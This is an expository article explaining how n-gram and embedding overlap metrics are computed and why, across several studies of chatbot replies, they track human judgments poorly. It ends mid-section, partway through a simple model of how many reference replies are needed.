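# Why n-gram and embedding overlap scores fail to track human judgments of assistant responses

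## How overlap scores are computed and compared with human ratings

People who build AI assistants need to know whether a new version gives better responses than the old one. The most trusted way to find out is to have people rate the responses, but this is slow and expensive, so for more than twenty years researchers in language technology have also relied on automatic scores. The oldest family of these scores compares each response with a reference, which is an answer to the same prompt that a person or, more recently, a strong model wrote in advance. A response that resembles the reference gets a high score.

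BLEU and ROUGE, the two best-known overlap scores, measure how much two texts resemble each other by counting the n-grams they share. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words, so "see a movie" contains three unigrams (single words), two bigrams and one trigram. Embedding scores use a model to turn each word or sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that words with similar uses get similar vectors. They then measure how close the vectors of the two texts are.

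N-gram and embedding scores both rest on the assumption that good responses look like the reference. This is reasonable for translation, where the source sentence determines what the text has to express, but two excellent responses to a prompt such as "What should I do this weekend?" may share neither words nor content. Researchers call this the one-to-many problem, and it is the main reason overlap scores have often agreed poorly with human ratings of open-ended responses. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) found such poor agreement for chatbots. How poor the agreement looks also depends on the details of the formulas, on what the raters had to judge, and on whether one compares single responses or whole systems.

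### The original purpose of BLEU and ROUGE

BLEU (short for "bilingual evaluation understudy") came out of machine translation research at IBM, where developers constantly needed to discard bad ideas and could not convene human judges for each one. In *Machine Translation Evaluation*, Papineni (2002) explained that professional translators write the references once, after which each evaluation takes seconds and costs almost nothing. The main difficulty, Papineni wrote, is that a sentence has many correct translations, which differ in word choice and order, so no single text can serve as the gold standard. BLEU therefore accepts several references for each sentence and adds up its counts over a whole test set before producing a score. Computed this way, its scores correlated with human judgments at 0.99 for Chinese-to-English translation and 0.98 for Arabic-to-English.

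ROUGE applied the same idea to summaries two years later. Human judges had been assessing summaries from many systems for the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a series of evaluations sponsored by the US standards institute NIST, and even a simple manual evaluation on that scale took over 3,000 hours. Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, offered a package of automatic measures as a replacement and tested them on three years of DUC data. For summaries of about 100 words of a single news document, nearly all the measures correlated with the human scores at 0.97 or above in the 2002 data. Correlations were lower for summaries of several documents. On 100-word summaries of that kind, ROUGE-L, the variant that later studies of dialogue use most, correlated with the human scores at only 0.49 to 0.62 with one reference, and somewhat higher with several.

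In that test, DUC's judges went through one human-written summary unit by unit and recorded how much of its content the system's summary covered, so they were measuring overlap with a reference by hand. Lin's high correlations are good evidence that counting words can stand in for a person who checks coverage, but much weaker evidence about which summary a reader would prefer.

### BLEU

BLEU starts from precision: of all the n-grams in the response, what share also occurs in a reference? Plain precision is easy to fool. Take the response "the the the the the the the" and the reference "the cat is on the mat". Every word of the response occurs in the reference, so its unigram precision is 7/7. BLEU prevents this by clipping. Each n-gram earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in any one reference, and since "the" occurs twice in this one, the clipped precision falls to 2/7. For a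 test set with candidate responses C, each with its references R, the clipped precision for n-grams g of length n is

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{C}\sum_{g} \min\big(\mathrm{count}_C(g),\ \max_{R}\,\mathrm{count}_R(g)\big)}{\sum_{C}\sum_{g} \mathrm{count}_C(g)}$$

The denominator is the number of n-grams in the response, which makes the quantity a precision. Liu and colleagues print a formula that divides by the reference's count instead, which would make it a recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that the response contains. This is probably a slip of notation, because they call the quantity a precision and explain the next component of BLEU by saying that precision favours short responses. Still, anyone who implements the formula as printed will get different numbers. For the response "the cat" and the reference "the cat is on the mat", unigram precision is 2/2, but the printed formula gives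 2/6.

That two-word response also shows why precision alone is not enough. It leaves out most of the content and still gets full marks. BLEU's remedy is a brevity penalty. Let c be the total length of the responses and r the total length of the references, counting for each response the reference nearest to it in length. Then

$$BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \ge r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c < r \end{cases}$$

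A response two thirds as long as its reference has its score multiplied by about 0.61. Responses that run too long get no separate penalty, because every extra word without a match already lowers the precision. The final score multiplies the penalty by the geometric mean of the precisions up to length N:

$$\text{BLEU-}N = BP \cdot \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p_n\right)$$

N is usually 4. According to Papineni, single-word matches reflect adequacy, roughly whether the right content is there, and longer matches reflect fluency.

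Because BLEU combines its four precisions with a geometric mean, the score is zero if any one of them is zero. This hardly ever happens over a test set of a thousand sentences, since some response will share four consecutive words with its reference, but it happens often for a single sentence. Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, pointed out that sentence-level BLEU scores can be meaningless for this reason, and that BLEU's designers intended it only for totals over a test set. Later implementations apply smoothing, which replaces the zeros with small positive values so that a single response can get a usable score. It is unclear how much that score means, which matters here because a study that compares BLEU with human ratings of individual responses uses BLEU at the level where its formula is weakest.

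### ROUGE

ROUGE-N instead measures recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that the candidate contains. This suits summaries, where the usual worry is that something important is missing.

ROUGE-L does away with a fixed n. It looks for the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with other words allowed in between. If the reference X has m words and the response Y has n,

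$$R = \frac{LCS(X,Y)}{m}, \qquad P = \frac{LCS(X,Y)}{n}, \qquad F = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,R\,P}{R + \beta^2 P}$$

With β = 1, F is the unweighted harmonic mean of recall and precision. Lin illustrates the advantage of ROUGE-L over bigrams with the reference "police killed the gunman". The candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share only the bigram "the gunman" with it, so ROUGE-2 gives them the same score although they report opposite events. The longest common subsequence has three words for the first candidate ("police the gunman") and two for the second ("the gunman"), so ROUGE-L gives them 0.75 and 0.5. This ranks them correctly, but ROUGE-L is still a coarse measure, since it gives 0.5 to a sentence that reverses who killed whom.

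For DUC, Lin set ROUGE-L's β parameter so high that only recall counted. Adding words to a summary could then never lower its score, because extra words cannot shorten the longest common subsequence. This did little harm at DUC, where the tasks set a target length for each summary. But assistants choose their own length, so a recall-only ROUGE-L rewards verbosity. Two studies that both report ROUGE-L may have used different values of β and therefore measured different things.

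### METEOR and embedding similarity

Banerjee and Lavie designed METEOR to improve on BLEU for translation. It first aligns the two texts word by word, pairing identical words, then words with the same stem ("computer" and "computers"), then synonyms from the WordNet database. From the aligned words it computes precision P and recall R and combines them as 10PR/(R + 9P), which gives most of the weight to recall. It then reduces the result by a fraction, 0.5 × (chunks/matches)³, where a chunk is an unbroken run of matched words in both texts. Scattered matches can therefore lose up to half of the score. "The president spoke to the audience", against the reference "the president then spoke to the audience", has six matches in two chunks and scores about 0.85.

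The simplest embedding score, which Liu and colleagues call the embedding average, averages the word vectors in each text and takes the cosine between the two averages. The cosine is 1 when the averages point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Since an average ignores word order, "the gunman police killed" and "police killed the gunman" get the same vector. A variant called vector extrema keeps the most extreme value in each dimension instead of the mean, on the theory that common words lie near the origin and so will be left out. A third method, greedy matching, compares individual words instead of whole-text vectors. It pairs each word of one text with its most similar word in the other, averages those similarities, repeats this in the other direction, and takes the mean of the two results.

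BERTScore updates greedy matching by using vectors from BERT, a language model that gives a word a different vector depending on the sentence around it. The "bank" of a river and the "bank" that lends money therefore get different vectors. Recall is the average similarity between each word of the reference and its best match in the response, precision is the same average taken over the words of the response, and the score is the harmonic mean of the two. Mehri, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog*, class BERTScore as a metric for generated text in general rather than one designed for dialogue.

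### Four replies to one invitation

Liu and colleagues give a short exchange that shows the problem with all of these scores. One speaker asks, "Why don't we go see a movie?" The reference reply is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." A model replies instead, "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" That reply is also acceptable. The table compares it with three made-up replies: the reference with one word changed, the reference cut short, and a paraphrase. The scoring ignores punctuation and capitalization, counts "let's" as one word, and uses no smoothing. ROUGE-L uses β = 1.

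| Reply | Does it make sense? | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out! | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Nah, I love that stuff, let's do something active. | no | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Nah, I hate that stuff. | yes | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| No thanks, films bore me, how about a run instead? | yes | 0 | 0 |

The second reply contradicts itself by turning the film down and giving a love of films as the reason, but it still scores well. Eight of its nine words occur in the reference. The changed word breaks two of the eight bigrams, three of the seven trigrams and three of the six 4-grams, so the precisions are 8/9, 6/8, 4/7 and 3/6. Their geometric mean is 0.66, which is also the BLEU score because the reply is exactly as long as the reference and the brevity penalty is therefore 1. The longest common subsequence has eight of the nine words, which gives a ROUGE-L score of 0.89.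 The METEOR score is 0.88.

The third reply has perfect precision at every n-gram length because all of its n-grams appear in the reference. It loses points only because it has five words and the reference has nine, which makes the brevity penalty e^(1 − 9/5), or 0.45. As a result, a short but clear answer scores lower than a nonsensical one.

The two replies that score zero do so for different reasons. The last one agrees with the reference on everything (no film, some exercise instead) but uses different words. Synonym matching and word vectors exist to deal with such cases, and a good embedding score may well recover much of the similarity. The reply about the Turing film accepts the invitation that the reference declines, so an accurate measure of similarity in meaning should rate it as different even with better embeddings. Better embeddings also offer little protection against the nonsense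 reply, at least when they are averaged, because eight of the nine word vectors in the average are the same as the reference's, and "love" and "hate" tend to occur in similar contexts.

### Correlation and agreement

One example proves little about a metric, so researchers collect human ratings for many responses, compute the metric's scores for the same responses, and measure how closely the two sets of numbers move together. They commonly use three correlation coefficients, each of which ranges from −1 (a perfect inverse relation) to 1 (a perfect positive relation), with 0 meaning no relation of the kind that coefficient measures.

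Pearson's r measures how well a straight line describes the relation. For metric scores x and human ratings y it is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's r applied to ranks instead of the raw values, so it measures only how consistently higher scores go with higher ratings. Kendall's τ takes the number of response pairs that the metric and the raters put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides the result by the total number of pairs.

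The choice of correlation coefficient can change how well a metric appears to track human ratings. If people rate four responses 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a metric scores them 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.90, the two orders match perfectly, so Spearman and Kendall both equal 1. Pearson is only 0.79 because the large jump to the last score makes the relationship nonlinear. BLEU on single responses often produces this sort of distribution, with many scores near zero and a few large ones, so Pearson may depend heavily on a handful of responses.

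Many recent collections of human judgments record which of two responses to the same prompt people prefer, instead of ratings. The natural measure for this data is pairwise agreement, the share of pairs in which the metric gives the higher score to the response that people chose. Random guessing would give 50%. Without ties, and over the same pairs, Kendall's τ is twice the agreement minus one, so an agreement of 60% corresponds to a τ of only 0.2. When a study pools responses to many prompts, a metric's correlation with human ratings can rise or fall because some prompts are easy or have short references. Comparing two responses to the same prompt cancels those differences.

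### Ranking systems and judging single responses

Researchers compute correlations at two levels. Response-level correlation compares metric scores with human ratings across individual responses. System-level correlation averages the scores and ratings for each system, then compares those averages across systems. The two correlations can be completely different. In the following invented data, three systems answer the same four prompts, people rate each response from 1 to 5, and a metric scores it from 0 to 1.

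| Prompt | A, people | A, metric | B, people | B, metric | C, people | C, metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.22 | 2 | 0.18 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.30 | 4 | 0.50 | 5 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.32 | 4 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.08 | 5 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.30 |
| Mean | 2.5 | 0.25 | 3.0 | 0.30 | 3.5 | 0.35 |

In the bottom row, the metric ranks C above B and B above A, as people do, and its Pearson correlation with the human ratings is 1. Across the twelve individual responses, the correlation is exactly 0. Each prompt allows three comparisons between systems, twelve in all, and the metric agrees with people in six of them. A developer could use this metric to decide which system to release, but it would be useless for picking the better of two responses for a user.

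Averaging over many responses can raise a metric's correlation with human ratings because its errors on single responses partly cancel, while real differences between systems remain. Banerjee and Lavie tested METEOR on seven systems' English translations of 920 Chinese sentences. Each sentence had four reference translations, and two judges rated the systems' output for adequacy and fluency. At the system level, METEOR's correlation with the judges was 0.964, compared with 0.817 for BLEU. With the same references and judges, METEOR's correlation for individual sentences within each system averaged 0.331.

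Impressive system-level figures can mislead for two reasons. First, they often rest on very few systems. Three systems can be ranked in only six orders, so a metric that assigned scores at random would reproduce the ranking in the table one time in six. Even with ten systems, as Lin notes, a Pearson correlation has to reach 0.632 to differ significantly from zero at the usual 95% level. Second, averaging removes only errors that vary from response to response. If one system regularly writes three paragraphs where the references have one sentence, its BLEU score will be lower on nearly every prompt, and averaging over more prompts won't correct this.

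### Human ratings as a criterion

All these comparisons treat the human rating as the truth. Papineni called collective human judgment "the gold standard of evaluation itself", and it is hard to think of a better standard for something like the quality of a conversation. But human ratings contain errors, and Mehri and colleagues collect considerable evidence of this. In one study they cite, ratings of the same utterance often differed significantly. A team in a chatbot competition found that one annotator's scores could shift with mood. Many studies have too few ratings to support their conclusions, and small changes in a question's wording change the answers.

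Raters disagree even in better-organised studies. The volunteers who judged chatbot replies for Liu and colleagues had a median Cohen's kappa of about 0.55 (a measure of agreement between two raters, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This disagreement limits how closely any metric can correlate with the ratings. If real differences between responses account for 64% of the variation in a set of ratings and the rest is noise, a metric that captured those differences perfectly would correlate with the ratings at √0.64, or 0.8. A metric whose true correlation was 0.5 would appear to reach 0.4. Noise therefore lowers the measured correlations, but it cannot explain a correlation near zero when the raters agree reasonably well.

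Researchers usually average several raters' scores to reduce the noise, which works if the raters are all trying to estimate the same thing. Sometimes they aren't, as when half of them like a brisk answer and the other half like a thorough one, and the average is then a middling score that neither half gave. Mehri and colleagues warn that ranking metrics by their correlation with such averages might even put the metrics in the wrong order, though they add that nobody had yet shown this to happen. They also report that raters are more reliable when they compare responses to the same context than when they assign absolute scores, which is one argument for pairwise data.

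A deeper problem is that the metric and the rater may be measuring different qualities. "Good" can mean fluent, relevant, informative, engaging or true, and studies use different names for the same quality, such as fluency, readability and grammaticality. A score for overlap with a factual reference might track accuracy quite well and still correlate poorly with ratings of how engaging a response is. Mehri and colleagues conclude that a low correlation does not by itself prove a metric bad, and that researchers should find out why the numbers diverge. They are right, but someone who wants to use BLEU to predict which of two assistants people will prefer still needs the score to track people's preferences, whatever else it measures well.

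## Chatbot replies on Twitter and Ubuntu, 2016

Around 2011, some researchers began to treat conversation as a kind of translation. They trained a system on Twitter exchanges to turn a message into a reply and scored the replies with BLEU, as translation researchers did. Other teams adopted the score for newer chatbots, often with only one reference reply per message. When Liu and colleagues presented their study in November 2016, they knew of only one earlier comparison between BLEU and human ratings of chatbot replies, and it had used several reference replies per message.

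These chatbots came before large language models and were much weaker than today's assistants. They generated or retrieved replies of a line or two, which were often unsuitable. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (Gao, Galley and Li, 2018) describes how such systems defaulted to "I don't know" because it is a plausible answer to almost any question.

### Twenty conversations with five replies each

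Liu and colleagues took conversations from casual chat on Twitter and from the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, in which people help each other with technical problems. They chose 20 conversations from each source and gathered five replies to each conversation, making 100 replies per dataset. One reply was a random line from elsewhere in the test data. Two were existing lines retrieved by TF-IDF, which looks for shared distinctive words, and by the Dual Encoder, a neural network trained to match replies to conversations. The fourth came from HRED, a neural network that composes new text word by word, and a person wrote the fifth. The reference was what the original participant had written next.

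Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department then rated how appropriate each reply was, from 1 to 5. The researchers dropped two who agreed too little with the others. Any two of the remaining 23 agreed only moderately, but their average ratings were very stable. When the researchers split the raters at random into two groups, the groups' scores had a Spearman correlation of about 0.95 on both datasets. Noise in the ratings therefore cannot have made a good metric look bad. The choice of replies should also have helped the metrics, since even a crude metric could get a respectable correlation by distinguishing random lines from sensible answers.

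The table gives the correlations for single replies. An asterisk marks those that differ significantly from zero at the 5% level.

| Metric | Twitter, Spearman | Twitter, Pearson | Ubuntu, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.17 | 0.13 | −0.03 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.36* | 0.39* | 0.04 |
| BLEU-3 | 0.34* | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34* | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
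| Embedding average | 0.23* | 0.20* | −0.14 |
| Greedy matching | 0.21* | 0.20* | 0.05 |
| Vector extrema | 0.21* | 0.18 | 0.09 |

On Ubuntu, no metric correlated significantly with the ratings by either coefficient. The researchers thought this was probably because a correct technical answer contains specific terms that the models rarely produced. They also suggested that acceptable replies may vary even more on Ubuntu than on Twitter.

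### Smoothing, stopwords and length

BLEU-4's correlation of 0.34 on Twitter looks like a modest success, but hardly any of the replies shared four consecutive words with their reference. Only four had a BLEU-4 score above 10⁻⁹. The rest owed their scores to smoothing. Let ε be the tiny constant that stands in for a zero precision, and suppose a reply shares some words and bigrams with its reference but nothing longer, and is long enough to avoid the brevity penalty. Then

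$$\text{BLEU-4} = (p_1\, p_2\, \varepsilon\, \varepsilon)^{1/4} = \sqrt{\varepsilon}\cdot\sqrt{\text{BLEU-2}}$$

With ε = 10⁻²⁰, a five-word reply that shares two words and one bigram with its reference has a BLEU-2 of 0.32 and a BLEU-4 of 5.6 × 10⁻¹¹. A nine-word reply with the same matches has 0.17 and 4.1 × 10⁻¹¹. The BLEU-4 scores are tiny, but they rank the replies in the same order as the BLEU-2 scores, which is why BLEU-4 appears to do nearly as well by Spearman's coefficient. Pearson's coefficient depends heavily on the few replies with a real four-word match, which probably explains why it drops from 0.39 for BLEU-2 to 0.14 for BLEU-4. Liu and colleagues concluded that BLEU-3 and BLEU-4 were noisy copies of BLEU-2, and recommended BLEU-2 to anyone still scoring dialogue with BLEU. They also noted that BLEU-2's correlation seemed to come mainly from a large cluster of replies with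 a score of zero. Among replies that shared a bigram with the reference, scores were only weakly related to quality.

The researchers then removed punctuation and stopwords (very common words such as "the" and "is") and computed BLEU again. On Twitter, BLEU-2's Spearman correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.20, and its Pearson correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.13. They took this as a sign that BLEU is sensitive to features that don't affect meaning. Surprisingly, BLEU-1's Spearman correlation barely changed, from 0.17 to 0.16, although removing common words should have affected a score based on single words at least as much.

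BLEU and METEOR also gave higher scores to replies about as long as the reference. Of the Twitter replies, 47 differed from the reference in length by at most six words, and 53 differed by more. BLEU-1 averaged 0.17 for the first group and 0.10 for the second, and METEOR averaged 0.24 and 0.21. Both differences were statistically significant, but the human ratings averaged 2.66 and 2.57, a difference well within chance. BLEU's formula is bound to produce some of this effect, which matters most in chat, where a two-word reply and a twenty-word reply can be equally good.

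### Two misjudged replies

Liu and colleagues printed two Twitter exchanges to show how the scores go wrong. In one, a user asks how many thousands of people a venue called Panaad can hold, and another gives the seating capacity. In the reference reply, the first user thanks the other for the information and wishes them a great evening. The proposed reply was "makes sense. thanks!" Raters scored it highly, but its embedding scores were low. Both replies express gratitude, but thanks make up only a small part of the reference, and averaging word vectors gives "thanks" no more weight than "about" or "the". The researchers suggested weighting words by importance.

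In the other exchange, someone says they have never felt more sad. A friend asks why, and the first speaker says it is a long story, asks whether the friend really wants to hear it, and thanks them for caring. In the reference reply, the friend says they have all day and don't mind hearing it, and adds "youre welcome". The proposed reply was "i know, i 'm just so happy for you", followed by a row of exclamation marks. Raters scored it low, but the embedding metrics scored it high, probably because "i" appears repeatedly in both texts and because "happy" and "welcome" may have similar vectors, since both turn up in friendly messages.

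A reader who had seen the first message would not make this mistake. The metrics compare the reply only with the reference, so the sadness in the first message, which makes "happy for you" absurd, does not affect the score. Better word vectors alone would not add that context. BLEU-2 does no better on this pair of exchanges. According to the paper, it gives both replies a score near zero, although people rated one high and the other low.

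### Significant differences between models

On Ubuntu, the embedding average showed highly significant differences between models, but its correlation with human ratings of single replies was −0.14. Liu and colleagues had compared several models by their average embedding scores before collecting any ratings, and the results looked like evidence of progress. The Dual Encoder scored 0.650, against 0.571 for the better of two TF-IDF systems. HRED scored 0.580, and LSTM, a simpler neural network that also composes text, scored only 0.130. The 95% confidence interval around each score was ±0.003.

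These two findings are compatible because a confidence interval answers a different question. If a metric's scores have standard deviation s over n replies, the interval around their mean is roughly

$$\bar{x} \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

A confidence interval narrows as the number of replies grows, whatever the metric measures. With enough replies, even the average number of times the letter "e" occurs would differ significantly between most pairs of chatbots. The researchers thought the embedding scores probably measured topicality, or how closely a reply stayed on the subject of the reference. The models may really have differed in topicality, but a reply can be on topic and still be a bad answer.

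Some of the statistically significant differences on Twitter were tiny. HRED's embedding average was 0.599 and the LSTM's was 0.593, each ±0.002. The paper describes HRED as significantly better than the LSTM in both domains, but both models scored 0.439 on greedy matching on Twitter.

This part of the argument has a gap because it compares average scores for whole models with correlations for single replies. The invented data in the previous section showed that a metric can rank systems perfectly and still be useless for single replies. Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Re-evaluating ADEM*, note that Gao, Galley and Li made a similar point when they proposed comparing correlations over a whole corpus instead of sentence by sentence. Experiments in *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018) confirmed that the level matters in practice, as the two kinds of analysis gave inconsistent results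 for automatically generated text.

Later ratings suggest that the embedding scores also misranked the models. In *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2017), people rated new Twitter replies from the same kinds of model and gave HRED's replies higher ratings than the Dual Encoder's. In 2016 the two models' embedding average scores on Twitter had been nearly equal, at 0.599 and 0.597.

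### Speaker markers and a larger dataset

With only 100 replies per dataset, a correlation has to reach about 0.20 to differ significantly from zero. BLEU-2's 0.36 is compatible with true values from roughly 0.17 to 0.52, and ROUGE's 0.12 with values from −0.07 to 0.31. These ranges are probably too narrow, since the replies came from only 20 conversations and replies to the same conversation share a reference. The study could show that no metric came close to the human raters, but not which metric was best.

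Lowe and colleagues, a team that included several authors of the 2016 study, then found a flaw in its data. Every utterance still began with a marker for the first, second or third speaker, left over from preparing the text for HRED. BLEU had counted these markers as words. If a reply and its reference began with the same marker and the same first word, they had a bigram in common whatever came next. Without the markers, almost all of the significant correlation disappeared:

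| Metric | Twitter, as published in 2016 | Twitter, markers removed |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.17 | −0.03 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| BLEU-3 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| ROUGE | 0.12 | −0.08 |

These are Spearman correlations, and none in the right-hand column is significant. The correction covers only word-overlap scores, so the 2016 embedding results may contain the same error.

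It may also explain the odd result with stopwords. If many of the shared bigrams consisted of a marker and a common first word such as "i", removing common words would destroy those bigrams but keep most single-word matches. That would lower BLEU-2 but not BLEU-1, which is what happened. The corrected results also no longer support the advice to prefer BLEU-2, because its correlation is lower than BLEU-4's and neither is statistically distinguishable from zero.

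Lowe and colleagues also collected a much larger dataset of 4,104 replies to 1,026 Twitter conversations, rated by workers on the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk. The Spearman correlations with these ratings were 0.04 for BLEU-2, 0.05 for BLEU-4, 0.06 for ROUGE and 0.02 for METEOR. With so many replies, even BLEU-4's 0.05 is statistically significant, but its square is 0.0025, so BLEU-4's ranking of the replies accounts for only about 0.25% of the variation in the human ranking. Each reply had only one rating, so noise must have lowered the correlations somewhat, but even if it had cut them in half, the true values would only be around 0.1.

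In a test portion of 616 replies from the larger dataset, people rated 237 replies 4 or 5 out of 5. After the researchers converted BLEU-2 and ROUGE to the same five-point scale, 146 of those 237 scored below 2 on both metrics. In one such case, someone remarks that several people have now recommended a Roku, and the reply is "because it's brilliant". A person rated the reply 5, but both metrics gave it the lowest possible score because the reference describes the other speaker's home computer setup.

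Human raters again gave similar scores whether or not a reply was close in length to its reference. Their average was 2.67 when the lengths were within six words of each other and 2.70 when they were further apart. ROUGE scores were still significantly higher for the replies closer in length.

Tests on other conversations gave similar results. *Towards Quantifiable Dialogue Coherence Evaluation* (2021) reported results for two chat datasets from a benchmark of 1,200 rated replies. ROUGE's correlation with human ratings, averaged over the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall coefficients, was 0.12 on one dataset and 0.00 on the other. BERTScore's was 0.20 and 0.03. *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (2021) found that word-overlap scores could consistently detect poor replies made up only of irrelevant words, but did badly on a dataset with more challenging replies. A metric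 may therefore look useful in a test with many very poor replies and stop being useful as chatbots improve.

### A metric trained on human ratings

Lowe and colleagues had collected their ratings in order to train a replacement for BLEU, which they called ADEM. It turns the conversation, the reference and the reply into vectors c, r and r̂, and computes

$$\text{score} = \frac{c^{\top} M \hat{r} + r^{\top} N \hat{r} - \alpha}{\beta}$$

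The first term measures how well the reply fits the conversation, and the second measures how well it fits the reference. Training sets the matrices M and N to bring the scores as close as possible to the human ratings, while the constants α and β put the initial scores on the five-point scale. On the 616 test replies, ADEM's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.43 with the human ratings. A version without the first term, which compares the reply only with the reference, still reached 0.35. This suggests that one reference may hold a good deal of information that BLEU misses.

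But ADEM may simply have learned to favor short replies. People tended to rate short replies higher, and a model trained on their ratings can learn this pattern from the reply alone. The researchers tried to prevent this by adjusting the mix of reply lengths in training, but one of them later wrote on ML Retrospectives, a site where researchers reassess their own papers, that this probably had not been enough. When a student tested the model on 84 replies written for the purpose, short irrelevant replies averaged 3.5, the same as short relevant ones. The researcher also disclosed that ADEM's scores had shown no correlation with the human ratings from the 2016 study on either Ubuntu or Twitter, even though ADEM was trained on Twitter text.

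Sai and colleagues tested ADEM on deliberately damaged text. Reference replies that people had rated highly scored 2.75 on average. They scored 2.75 again with their words in reverse order, and 2.73 with the words jumbled. Repeating the conversation back as the reply raised the average to 3.03. ADEM's correlation of 0.43 on its own test data is therefore weak evidence of how it would judge a new chatbot, or of how informative a single reference is.

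### Rankings of whole systems

Lowe and colleagues tested whether metrics that fail on single replies could still rank whole systems correctly, using replies from TF-IDF, the Dual Encoder, HRED and people. Across the average scores of these four sources, the Pearson correlation with human ratings was 0.31 for BLEU-2, −0.54 for BLEU-4, 0.27 for ROUGE and 0.95 for ADEM. They concluded that word-overlap metrics were "completely deficient" for evaluating dialogue because these metrics failed to rank even four systems correctly.

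Four systems cannot support such a strong conclusion. If two unrelated quantities follow normal distributions and one measures them on four systems, Pearson's r is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. The p-value, which is the probability of getting a correlation at least this far from zero by chance, is then simply

$$p = 1 - |r|$$

The published p-values fit this formula exactly. BLEU-4's correlation of −0.536 has a p-value of 0.464, so a metric that assigned scores at random would produce a correlation at least that strong almost half the time. Only a correlation beyond ±0.95 would be significant. ADEM's 0.954 is just above that threshold, but ADEM was trained on replies from the same four sources.

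Sato, Akama and colleagues (2020) used more systems in *Evaluating Dialogue Generation Systems via Response Selection*, training ten chatbots on film and television subtitles. Five people rated each chatbot's reply to each of 56 everyday conversations, and the researchers ranked the chatbots by their average ratings. They computed the overlap scores on 7,393 conversations, so chance variation in the metrics' averages should have been small. When they split the human ratings into two groups, the groups' rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.87, so people clearly saw differences between the systems. The correlations between the metrics' rankings and the human ranking were −0.36 for BLEU-1, 0.09 for BLEU-2, 0.07 for METEOR and 0.35 for ROUGE-L.

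With ten systems, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, and none of these is close. BLEU-2's true correlation could be anywhere from roughly −0.6 to 0.7, so it probably doesn't rank such chatbots as well as a second group of raters would, but it could still be of some use. ROUGE-L's true correlation could be even higher, given its observed value of 0.35.

Sato and colleagues proposed scoring chatbots on how well they choose a reply, without comparing the chatbots' own replies with a reference. They gave each chatbot a conversation and four candidate replies, and counted how often it assigned the highest probability to the right one. This avoids the one-to-many problem, because acceptable replies outside the list don't affect the score. To keep the chatbots from relying on shared vocabulary, the researchers picked wrong candidates that resembled the right one. In a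 conversation about taking a photograph, for example, all four candidates contain the word "focus". The test's ranking of the chatbots had a correlation of 0.48 with the human ranking, which was higher than for any overlap score but also not significant (p = 0.19).

Despite the weak evidence for automatic scores, the organisers of two competitions, ConvAI2 and the sixth Dialog System Technology Challenge, used them to filter entries before any human evaluation (Ji, Graham and colleagues, 2022, *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*). This may have eliminated the system that people would have liked best, and the later human ratings could not have revealed the mistake.

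## Everyday dialogue with several references: why one is too few

The Twitter and Ubuntu studies compared each reply with only the message that came next in the original conversation. Papineni had designed BLEU for several references, so testing it with one may have been unfair. To check, researchers collected extra replies to everyday conversations. Using these as additional references raised the correlations with human ratings considerably, but the gains leveled off with the metrics still far from matching human ratings.

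### Different words and different content

Two acceptable replies to the same message can differ only in wording, as "I'll get it right away" and "One moment, I'll bring it over" do. They can also differ in content, as when one person accepts an invitation to see a film and another declines it.

Translations of the same sentence can differ enormously in wording alone. Bojar, Macháček and colleagues (2013), in *Scratching the Surface of Possible Translations*, built a tool that lets translators specify millions of possible translations in a compact form. But the source sentence fixes what a translation has to express, so good translations usually share names, numbers and key terms. Synonym lists and word vectors can match much of the wording that differs.

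In conversation, good replies also differ in content. *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (Gupta, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of someone who calls 911 to report a break-in. The reference reply is "When was this break-in?", but the operator could just as well ask whether anyone is hurt, or promise to send someone right away. Two good replies can even take opposite positions. In an example from *RADE* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2023), the speaker in the reference reply shops online, while the speaker in another acceptable reply objects that Amazon is expensive.

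A better measure of meaning does not solve this problem, because it would still give an acceptance a low score whenever the reference is a refusal. Loosening the measure until any reply about films gets credit would also give credit to nonsense about films. To tell good replies from bad ones, a metric needs either the conversation itself or a reference with the right content.

### A simple model of coverage

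With more references, the chance improves that one of them has the same content as the reply. The following model is only an illustration and does not rest on any data. Suppose that acceptable replies to a message fall into m types, such as accepting, declining and asking which film is on, and that good replies and references are equally likely to be of any type. One reference misses the type of a good reply with probability 1 − 1/m. If the references are independent, all k of them miss it with probability (1 − 1/m)^k, so the chance that at least one has the right type is

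$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)^k$$

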